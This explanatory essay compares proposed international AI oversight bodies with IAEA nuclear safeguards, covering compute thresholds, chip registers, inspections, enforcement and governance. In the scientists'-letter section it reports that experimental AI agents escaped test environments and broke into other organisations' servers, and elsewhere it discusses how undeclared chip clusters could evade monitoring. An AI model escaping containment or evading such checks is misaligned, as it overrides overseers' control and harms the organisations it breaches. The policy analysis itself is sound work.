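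*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has mostly the same rules as the coalition plan, but a new International Superintelligence Agency would enforce them. The agency would have a conference of all members, a council and a secretariat, much like the IAEA's three organs. The coalition plan would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a medium-sized training run in writing. Under the treaty, the agency's own staff would review the run, and it could go ahead if they did not reply within 30 days, unless they extended the deadline.

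The Norwegian–Finnish declaration of September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is about a page long and has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when a model crosses a "capability threshold".

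The phrase "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres or publishing test methods for national authorities to use. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the declaration is not binding and does not define the thresholds.

The two sponsors were also flexible about where the institution would sit. Stubb, the Finnish president, personally preferred something like the IAEA within the UN. But he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN connection, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre, Norway's prime minister, hoped the G7 and G20 would take it up because they are more focused.

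The fourth text is an open letter from scientists, published on 13 October 2026. It followed several cases in which AI models escaped from their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. The best known was in July, when experimental OpenAI agents got into servers at Hugging Face, a company that provides a platform for building AI applications.

dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. They want developers to keep models with hacking abilities off outside networks by default. An international body would then work out safer ways to connect such models and keep a record of containment failures. Companies would have to report these failures, and the reports would eventually become public.

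None of the letter's three recommendations would give this body inspectors. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the signatories also want independent oversight and consider the companies' voluntary promises inadequate. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential threat. Even if he is right, that is not much of an objection to the letter, because engineers usually deal with such failures through containment standards and failure reports.

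Politicians were divided too. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, thought the EU's AI Act already covered the risk. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing an international "technology stability" board, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026).

| | Purpose | What triggers oversight | Inspection powers | Membership | On a breach |
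|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China coalition (MIRI) | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Training above 10²² operations, or a cluster of more than 16 leading AI chips | Constant monitoring of data centres, approval of training runs, short-notice inspections | United States and China in charge at first, open to all states | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Superintelligence Agency treaty | The same | The same | Similar, but run by the agency | All states that join, with one vote each in the conference | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, and sabotage or military force as a last resort |
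| Norwegian–Finnish declaration | Keep AI under human control without widening the gap in access | Planned release of a model, or a capability threshold still to be defined | Independent testing before release, otherwise undefined | UN member states | Not stated |
| Scientists' letter | Stop models from escaping during tests | Hacking ability, or a containment failure | None for the new body, which relies on compulsory reports | Not stated | Failures eventually become public |

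The most important difference is in the third column. People are worried about what AI models can do, so Scher and colleagues would prefer a capability threshold as the trigger. But they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the compute in advance.

An institution that brings states together when a model crosses a capability threshold would therefore do so after the model exists. That may be too late, because a model can be dangerous before its public release. The Hugging Face attack took place during testing, which is why the scientists' letter starts with containment.

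Testing also depends on governments allowing it. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to CNA. If the United States would do this to a close ally, an international agency could not assume it would get access.

### Counting chips instead of uranium

The two MIRI-linked drafts come closest to nuclear safeguards, with AI chips in the place of uranium. They start by sorting training runs by size. Training a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, called floating-point operations, and the drafts use the total to set three bands:

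- Below 10²² operations, anyone can train a model without telling the inspectors.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers have to report the run in advance, hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and get approval.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues placed near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation to train as the limit allows. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Developers have published many of these models, so no agency could take them back. The drafts instead limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations.

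Inspectors cannot see a training run from outside, so they would begin with the hardware. Any group of linked chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building under monitoring. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would own that many. The number also fits the limits on training:

**Training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second for each chip × share of that speed achieved)**

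An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. Sixteen of them running at half speed would reach 10²² operations, where the middle band starts, in just over a week, and 10²⁴, where the banned one starts, in two years. Somebody with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore get into the middle band fairly easily, but would take a long time to reach the banned one.

At the same efficiency, however, a large data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. Even an inspector who came every day could miss the whole run, so both drafts require continuous monitoring at declared sites.

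Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared buildings and submit a register. The register would list each chip's location, type and serial number, where it has one, and how the chips are connected. The country would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had certified their destruction.

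With these records, inspectors could do a version of the sum they use for uranium:

**Chips on the last register + chips received − chips sent away − chips destroyed = chips that should be there**

If a country had registered 40,000 chips, then received 5,000, exported 2,000 and destroyed 500 under supervision, inspectors should find 42,500. Chips are much easier to count than the depleted uranium in South Africa's cylinders.

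The accounting would also start earlier than it does for uranium. Inspectors would follow the chips from the factory, along with the special memory they need. This is practical because the industry is concentrated. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that the company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

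### What are the chips doing?

A correct count of the chips would not show what they had been used for, since a chip looks the same after training an illegal model. The drafts let companies continue inference, which is running a finished model to answer users' questions, for existing models, so inspectors need to distinguish it from training.

Inspectors would have several ways to tell the two apart. Operators would declare what their chips were working on, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to see whether the results matched. They could also install cameras and measure electricity use, heat and network traffic.

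The simplest method may be to slow down the connections between chips. With 2025 techniques, training needs much faster connections than inference, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but not train a large model efficiently. If inspectors still could not be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Some of this technology does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues would like chips with built-in controls that inspectors could check remotely, but think secure versions would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need physical access.

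All this assumes that countries declare their chips. The authors think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find because of their size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find, yet the rule starts at just over 16 chips. To find small clusters, an agency would depend heavily on each government to search its own territory honestly, and it could rely least on the governments most likely to cheat.

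The drafts try to address this through intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Under the treaty, a majority of the agency's council could order an inspection of any suspicious site, and the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Such inspections would be limited to 20 per country each year. A member could also use its own satellites and pass on what it found.

Rules like these would close the gap that South Africa used, because a member would have to declare every large cluster on its territory, including those it built without outside help. This requirement is closer to the NPT than to the original Statute, and the United States and China would have to accept it too.

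### Why the drafts also ban research

A serious weakness of compute limits is that AI developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. To offer the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. Before long, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both wrong and impractical.

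They conclude that an agreement would have to restrict research. The treaty draft would restrict work on better training methods, more efficient AI chips, ways to train models on consumer hardware and new kinds of AI. Inspectors could interview scientists, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors inside organisations they considered risky. Supervised training runs could use only techniques from an approved list.

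This part has no equivalent in the IAEA Statute, which allows any member to do nuclear research and covers only the material and equipment involved. Free societies would also find it the hardest part to accept. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about it, but their argument is hard to reject if the aim is to stop progress for decades. The chip rules alone would probably be enough for a shorter pause, or for one that aimed only to slow AI down.

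The agency would also need to be able to change the compute limits quickly. Under both drafts, the head of the technical staff could tighten them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The IAEA's stalled amendment on Board seats concerned a different kind of question, but it suggests keeping rules that may need urgent changes out of the main treaty.

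### Punishment

The proposed Superintelligence Agency would have far more power than the IAEA over a state that broke the rules. Its council could demand extra monitoring, make the state give up chips and call for sanctions.

*If Anyone Builds It* provides for "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including sabotage by hacking and military attacks on AI hardware. A single member could take such action if it had credible evidence that somebody was building superintelligence, and the council would review the decision afterwards. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression. Members could also act against countries that had never joined or had left. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and then remove or disable its large clusters under supervision.

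These penalties have the same weakness as the ones Baruch proposed in 1946. Members might well punish a small country, but an attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war. The legal basis for penalising countries outside the treaty is also weak, because a treaty generally cannot take away the rights of states that have not joined it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence, and stretches it to cover attacks on AI systems that are still being developed.

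The US–China version avoids part of this problem because either government could veto the technical body's decisions. But neither could then use the agreement's procedures to punish the other. Each would have to rely on withdrawal, threats and its own intelligence services, roughly as it does today.

The declaration has no penalties, and the letter relies on publicity for enforcement. Publicity is a real sanction for a company with customers and investors, but not for a military laboratory.

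### Help as well as control

None of the four texts would give an AI agency as firm a duty to spread AI as the Statute gives the IAEA to spread nuclear technology.

The two MIRI-linked drafts mostly offer members permission rather than help. Members could keep using existing AI and buy new chips under supervision, while non-members would normally get neither chips nor the machines to make them. This would give countries that could afford data centres a strong reason to join, but it would offer little to those that could not. The treaty draft does let members contribute voluntarily towards training and "beneficial uses of safe AI", but poorer IAEA members have long complained about aid funded this way.

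This part of the proposal is understandably small. The proposal treats more capable AI as itself the danger, so an agency that promoted AI would be working against its own inspectors. The IAEA has a milder version of the same conflict.

The Norwegian–Finnish declaration keeps more of the promotional task. Its signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and they ask governments and regional organisations, not the new institution, to give every region scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. But this would mainly help regions judge AI models rather than build or buy them. The scientists' letter drops promotion and deals only with containment.

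### What the UN already has

The UN has no body that can inspect an AI company. The two AI bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025 are for information and discussion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* compares it to the UN's climate science panel. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss how to respond.

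In September 2026 the panel published a short report on AI safety and the risk that people could lose control of AI. Guterres welcomed the report and the Norwegian–Finnish declaration, and encouraged outside experts, including those at leading AI companies, to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). He had to encourage them because the panel cannot demand anything from them. It can tell governments what the evidence shows, but it lacks an IAEA inspector's power to ask to inspect records.

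The UN also handles assistance separately. Its network for building AI skills has 27 centres in five regions, and Guterres has proposed a fund to pay for more of this work, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Ho and colleagues suggested a similar division in 2023, with different bodies for science, access and control, but the UN so far has no body for control.

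Guterres tried to start filling the gap on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He called for a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" with independent oversight. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that he wanted governments to develop it within the next year, starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The formal call from Bridgetown was a more modest one for governments to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

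A framework is also much less than an agency, because it could end up as a set of principles that each government applies in its own way. Guterres did not propose international inspectors. His term ends in December, so he will not be in office to press for the framework, and the UN has not yet chosen his successor. In September 2025, more than 200 researchers and public figures had asked governments to agree on enforceable "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Five weeks before that deadline, governments had not started to negotiate even the looser framework.

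The summit's one idea about enforcement came from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. He said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, and that companies should have to accept its principles before they could sell in a market. This resembles Trager and colleagues' plan to enforce standards through trade. Large markets could begin without waiting for the United States and China to agree on an agency, but someone would still have to check whether companies were following the principles.

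## Where does the comparison between nuclear and AI control hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds fairly well for AI hardware and badly for finished models. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could count those chips roughly as they count nuclear fuel, but nobody can recall a model that people have copied. An AI agency would also share the IAEA's main weakness, which is that it depends on governments to let inspectors in and to act on what they find. For example, inspectors have not seen Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium since June 2025.

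*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, and many advise against copying any single existing institution. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because working out why a nuclear rule would fail for AI is itself instructive.

### Can inspectors count software?

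*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) makes the main technical objection to the comparison. A nuclear bomb needs special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them on a routine visit. AI, by contrast, is mostly software, and developers have already published many models for anyone to download.

The usual reply is to count chips instead. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage thinks chips would be much easier to track than nuclear material, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. The comparison is a bit loose because it sets companies against countries, but his point that chips have few suppliers stands.

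Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 study Hatz summarises, also favour controlling chips but concede two limits. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect than nuclear material. And once someone releases a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves), other people can run it without repeating the training.

Bomb designs and model weights can both leak. Someone with a bomb design still needs uranium, while someone with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, which is far fewer than it took to train. An agency could therefore control who trains new models much better than who uses existing ones.

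People can also use chips remotely, which they cannot do with uranium. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An international register would show where the chips were but not who was using them, so inspectors would also need the data centres' customer records.

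Afina and Lewis are right that uranium leaves traces, but these only help inspectors who can get into the building. South Africa enriched uranium for years in a plant that inspectors could not enter. Access matters at least as much as physical traces, and an AI agency could negotiate for access too.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) studies more than 50 years of nuclear verification. According to Hatz, it concludes that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, provided governments focus on things like chips and develop the methods in advance. The IAEA did not develop its methods in advance, and opened in 1957 without any safeguards rules.

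### Companies in place of governments

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the Baruch Plan and its lessons for AI, lists several differences between the two cases. One is that governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies develop most AI and will probably keep doing so whatever governments do.

Private ownership of AI matters less than it seems, because a treaty can bind governments, which can in turn bind companies. The IAEA already checks the nuclear material records of privately owned power stations under its agreements with states.

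The American government also showed in the summer of 2026 that it can control a leading AI company. According to Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, an export-control order took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later the government let about a hundred American institutions use it. Such a government could enforce an international rule on its companies, though it might not want to.

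Accascina thinks AI companies have their own reasons to cooperate. They already let British and American government institutes test their models, and an international certificate could reassure customers elsewhere and save the companies from dealing with different rules in every country. This is plausible for testing finished models, but less so for inspecting training code, because a leak could help a competitor or a rival state. An AI agency could expect almost every company to plead commercial secrecy, as South Africa did.

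### Where does civilian use end?

Nuclear inspectors have a fairly clear measure of danger in how far uranium is enriched. AI models have no such measure, and the same model might help one biologist design a vaccine and another design a weapon.

But the nuclear line is less clear than that suggests. Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far above what most power reactors need, while denying that it wanted a bomb. Brundage notes that people broadly agreed on the facts about Iran's programme, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Inspectors can measure enrichment much more easily than they can establish a government's intentions. The agency deals with this by treating certain materials as sensitive whatever their owner plans.

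A limit on training compute would work similarly, because it would apply regardless of the model's purpose. But it would also restrict many harmless projects, which would do far more economic harm than it did with uranium. When governments first discussed controlling atomic energy, the industry was tiny and its economic value unclear. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI is already a major technology in use around the world. Governments would therefore face strong pressure to set the limit high or allow many exceptions.

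They could also try to make dangerous activities easier to recognise. Hatz cites a 2024 paper by Hickey on the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Hickey argues that future AI agreements will depend on making permitted and restricted systems technically distinguishable. Slowing the connections between chips to prevent large training runs is one attempt to do this.

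### Sixteen years

The IAEA was founded more than three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it, and it gained broad inspection powers only with the NPT, sixteen years after his proposal. By then France and China had joined the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as nuclear powers.

AI could change far more in that time. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A model that needs 10,000 chips when someone proposes an agency would need many fewer when it opens, if the founders took as long as they did in the 1950s:

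**10,000 × (1/3)^3.6 ≈ 190 chips**

Intelligence services could probably find the site with 10,000 chips. They could not count on finding one with 190.

The original delay was partly political, because the Soviet Union took more than a year and a half to join the negotiations. Governments that already agreed on an agency's purpose could move faster.

A smaller first step would be a UN unit to evaluate AI models, which Accascina proposes building from facilities the UN already has. The unit would invite companies to extend their voluntary testing agreements with the British and American governments to include it. It could open fairly quickly, but it would have access only to what companies chose to share.

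Even after an agency opened, it might be too slow for some emergencies. A country's "breakout time" is how long it would need to build a nuclear bomb once it decided to. According to Brundage, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed for a breakout time of about a year, which would leave time to negotiate. He thinks the equivalent for some AI dangers could be hours or even seconds, though nobody knows. A Board that meets five times a year could not respond in time, so the safeguards would have to be working before anything went wrong.

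### Iran before and after the strikes

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) uses Iran to show how much the agency depends on powerful states. Around 2000 Iran had a secret nuclear programme, which Iranian whistleblowers exposed. Inspectors investigated, the agency reported Iran to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. Under the agreement that Brundage mentions, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief.

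The agreement took effect in 2016, and the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran responded by increasingly restricting inspections over the following years, according to Kleine Zeitung's *IAEA bringt Iran im Atomstreit vor UNO-Sicherheitsrat*.

The agency still knew a great deal in early June 2025. Its inspectors were at Iranian sites almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount that the agency treats as enough to make a bomb possible.

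On 12 June the Board found that Iran was not complying with its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned a visit for 13 June, the day the bombing began (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). Israel attacked first, and the United States joined during the 12-day war.

| | Early June 2025 | November 2026 |
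|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg | Amount and location unverified |
| Less enriched uranium | 8,599.6 kg | Location unknown |
| Three working enrichment plants | Under inspection | Destroyed or badly damaged, no access |
| New plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June | Never inspected, exact location unconfirmed |
| Bushehr nuclear power station | Under inspection | Undamaged, inspected in September |

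A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the heaviest fighting was over by April. In November, Grossi reported that the agency was "not able to conclude" that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Without access, inspectors could not tell whether Iran was building a bomb, so he was not accusing it of doing so.

The IAEA's Board could do little except vote. In June 2026 it demanded information and access from Iran by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026). In September, 23 members voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Western diplomats told Kleine Zeitung that they did not expect the Council to act, since Russia and China can both veto action.

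At another Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They said that inspectors had long been ready to return and faced no technical obstacle.

Iran argues that it has no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has also asked whether the Board is giving political cover to Iran's enemies. He pointed out that the attacks began less than 24 hours after the Board's finding in June 2025, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*.

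The attack must have taken far longer than a day to prepare, so its timing does not show that the Board caused it. But sites that Iran had opened to inspectors were still bombed, which gives other governments a reason to hesitate before declaring their own. The United States made this worse by offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran objected that the reward might tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi promised to protect confidential information.

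Brundage, writing during the bombing of Iran, supports an "IAEA for AI" but takes the war as proof that one would not be enough. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings, and the war happened anyway. He thinks the crisis might have been avoided if the 2015 nuclear agreement had still been in place.

This reading seems fair. The agency found the problem and measured it well, and it lost track of the uranium only after other governments had abandoned diplomacy and Iran had shut inspectors out. An AI agency could likewise establish the facts well but have little control over what happened next.

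An AI agency would also face what Brundage calls the "last mile" problem. Inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres fairly easily, but not the largest thousand. They might also miss a company switching off an important safety feature because it slowed down research.

### Would the United States and China agree?

Critics often say that the United States and China would never open their AI laboratories to an international body. Accascina replies that a deal between the United States and the Soviet Union looked just as impossible in 1953, yet they created the IAEA four years later because both preferred "mutual visibility".

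The agreement was surprising, as he says, but he is wrong about why it happened. The superpowers could agree on the Statute because it did not require them to accept inspections, and because both had reasons to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

The IAEA could still do useful work with the superpowers exempt, since it was mainly meant to watch countries that did not yet have the bomb. An AI agency could not do useful work if it exempted the United States and China, because they have most of the world's frontier AI, and so most of what people want the agency to control. The failed talks of 1946 are a closer comparison than those of the 1950s, because they were about controls that would have bound both superpowers.

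Zaidi and Dafoe think that better policymaking would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. One reason was the order of its steps. Henry Wallace, then the American commerce secretary, complained that his country was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards, their uranium and scientific progress, before it decided whether to keep playing.

Another reason was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed targets for it to attack. Support was also weaker than it looked, because Baruch and his team wanted a deal only if the United States did not have to make serious compromises.

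The first two problems would probably return with AI. A register of data centres would show each side what the other had and where. The bombing of Iran's declared sites has made this fear harder to dismiss.

Zaidi and Dafoe also found some grounds for hope in the events of 1946, when radical proposals became official policy and even cynics supported them for a while. They thought that today's great powers understood each other better and had less opposed interests than the superpowers of 1946, but they wrote this in 2021, before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. They also warned that AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. Once a country can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack, it gains less from each further bomb, but it may still want a better AI model even if it already has a strong one.

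The 1945 bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also shown what governments were trying to control. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. The escapes from test environments in 2026 have weakened the claim that worries about losing control of AI are hypothetical, but they are not comparable to Hiroshima, and experts still disagree about their significance.

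In February 2026 the US government rejected global governance of AI. That September it agreed with China to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a title that uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would share good practice in testing models and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

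Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

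Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulation, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". These statements are compatible if he means national rules and deals with China, but they leave little room for an international agency.

The dialogue is closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to the IAEA. The dialogue could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but neither government taking part has agreed to let anyone inspect its companies. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would continue.

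A 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz summarises, argues that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of the bomb. The United States and China do not yet share a similar view of AI.

### The case for aviation

Some critics would rather copy the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets safety standards for international flights. Regroup Playbook, a newsletter, recounts how delegates from more than 50 countries negotiated its founding treaty in Chicago in 1944. Britain and the United States could not agree on who should control routes and fares, so they left most of those decisions to separate deals between countries. They agreed much more easily on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. An AI version would set common safety standards and leave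 chip exports to other negotiations. It could also copy aviation's system for reporting accidents and near misses, which protects people who admit honest mistakes but does not excuse gross negligence. Afina and Lewis prefer other models, including the US Food and Drug Administration for approving products and the UN's climate panel for assessing evidence.

Aviation is a good model for AI testing standards and incident reports, which most governments and companies can accept. But ICAO leaves enforcement to national regulators, and its treaty does not cover military aircraft. ICAO works partly because a government can refuse to let an unsafe foreign plane land, whereas a dangerous AI model can cause harm abroad without anyone's permission. An "ICAO for AI" could make ordinary AI products safer, but it could not assure the United States or China that the other was keeping to a limit on training.

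### What would carry over

Nuclear accounting is the most useful practice to copy, with chips in place of uranium. It would work only if all the main countries that make and use advanced chips took part, and getting them to do so may become harder with time. Bessent says China is ordering few of the American chips it can still buy while it tries to develop its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. Once China can make enough advanced chips, inspectors will have more factories to watch and the United States will have less to offer in return for access.

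The separation between finding facts and punishing states is also worth keeping. Brundage stresses that inspectors need a reputation for neutrality, and they would lose it quickly if governments thought the inspectors were choosing targets. But the separation is useful only if the governments that receive the findings have agreed beforehand how to respond to a breach.

The 1957 arrangement, under which the most powerful states inspected others and exempted themselves, would not work for AI. The United States and China would both have to accept inspection, and they would need some assurance that declaring a data centre would not make it a target. India and Pakistan set a precedent for such an assurance outside the IAEA in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, even in years when they were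 close to war.

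## Who would govern an AI agency, and what would other states receive?

The founders of the IAEA argued about who would sit on its Board and what states without nuclear technology would get for accepting its rules. An AI agency would face both arguments. Copying the 1957 seat formula would give strange results, and a board drawn only from the leading AI states would leave out almost every developing state. China and the United States are already making separate offers of access to AI, and either could withdraw its offer.

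### The 1957 formula with chips in place of uranium

The IAEA's original formula reserved Board seats for the five "most advanced" states, a measure that included uranium production, and for the leading state in each region that had none of those five.

What follows is only an illustration of how the formula might work for AI. It keeps the eight regions of 1957 and tries three measures: the compute on a state's territory, the chips it makes and the minerals it mines. The leading state in each region always gets a seat, because it either makes the top five or represents its region. The total is:

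**Designated seats = 5 + (8 − regions represented in the top five)**

Ranked by computing power, the United States and China would clearly come first and second. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it knew of, and China about 15 per cent. The next three places would be close and could change with every large new data centre.

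Taiwan is far ahead in chip manufacturing because of TSMC. Which country leads in minerals depends on which minerals count. China produces nearly all the world's gallium, which is used in some chips, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, which is used mostly in batteries.

The United States would hold North America's seat and India would hold South Asia's under any of these measures. The table shows four regions where the choice of measure matters more. The entries are rough judgements because governments do not publish comparable figures.

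| Region in 1957 | By compute | By chip manufacture | By minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa and the Middle East | Probably the United Arab Emirates | Israel | Democratic Republic of the Congo (cobalt) |
| Far East | China | South Korea, if Taiwan cannot join | China (gallium, rare earths) |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Malaysia or Australia | Singapore | Indonesia (nickel) or Australia (lithium) |
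| Latin America | Brazil | No clear leader | Chile (copper) or Brazil (niobium) |

The seat for Africa and the Middle East would go to a different country each time. Israel has advanced chip factories, but several governments in the region do not recognise it. Like South Africa in 1957, Israel would hold a seat that its neighbours would probably not have voted to give it.

The IAEA later made Africa a region of its own. In an AI agency with the same regions, South Africa would probably get the African seat if the test were compute, as it once did because of its uranium, while Congo would have a better claim if the test were minerals. Congolese uranium helped Belgium get a place on the Board in 1957, whereas a minerals test would now credit Congo itself. But a state can mine cobalt without being able to test an AI model, just as South Africa could extract uranium before it had a reactor.

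The result also depends on whether the formula counts mines and data centres by location or by owner. Chinese companies own many of Congo's largest cobalt mines, and American companies run many data centres abroad, so counting by owner would give much of the credit back to China and the United States.

In Western Europe, the wording of the rule could determine which state got a seat. The Netherlands would have the best claim if making chip-printing machines counted, because of ASML, but Germany or Ireland might take its place if only chips counted. If the five leading chip states were South Korea, the United States, Japan, China and the Netherlands, they would cover three of the eight regions, so the board would have 5 + (8 − 3) = 10 designated seats. The Far East would hold three of them, and Africa and the Middle East together would hold one.

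Taiwan would be the hardest case. It makes most of the chips, but it is not a UN member, so the IAEA's original membership rule would keep it out. An AI agency could still carry out inspections there, as the IAEA does for nuclear material even though Taiwan is not a member. But Taiwan would have to follow rules that China, which claims the island as its territory, had helped to write.

Any indicator in a founding treaty could also age badly, as uranium production did once the United States had enough of its own.

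### A small club or everyone?

The arguments for a small board are secrecy and speed. Only a few states have much frontier AI to inspect, and they would have to reveal valuable code and the layout of their data centres. Each extra government that sees this information could leak it. A small group can also agree on a response faster, which matters if some AI emergencies unfold within hours.

A former chief of staff at the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, makes a related argument in IPS Journal. When governments set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shock of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering in 1989, they started work without waiting for a perfect institution. Both bodies began with a small group of mostly rich countries. The task force now publishes lists of countries with weak controls, including non-members, and banks pay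 attention to them, so a small body can make rules for almost every country.

Developing states have reason to dislike this. Imran Khalid, a columnist writing in the Mail & Guardian, complains that they take part in the OECD and the G7 mainly "as passive observers" and then have to adopt the resulting rules to keep access to markets. In his view, Western and Chinese bodies both write standards that protect their own industries.

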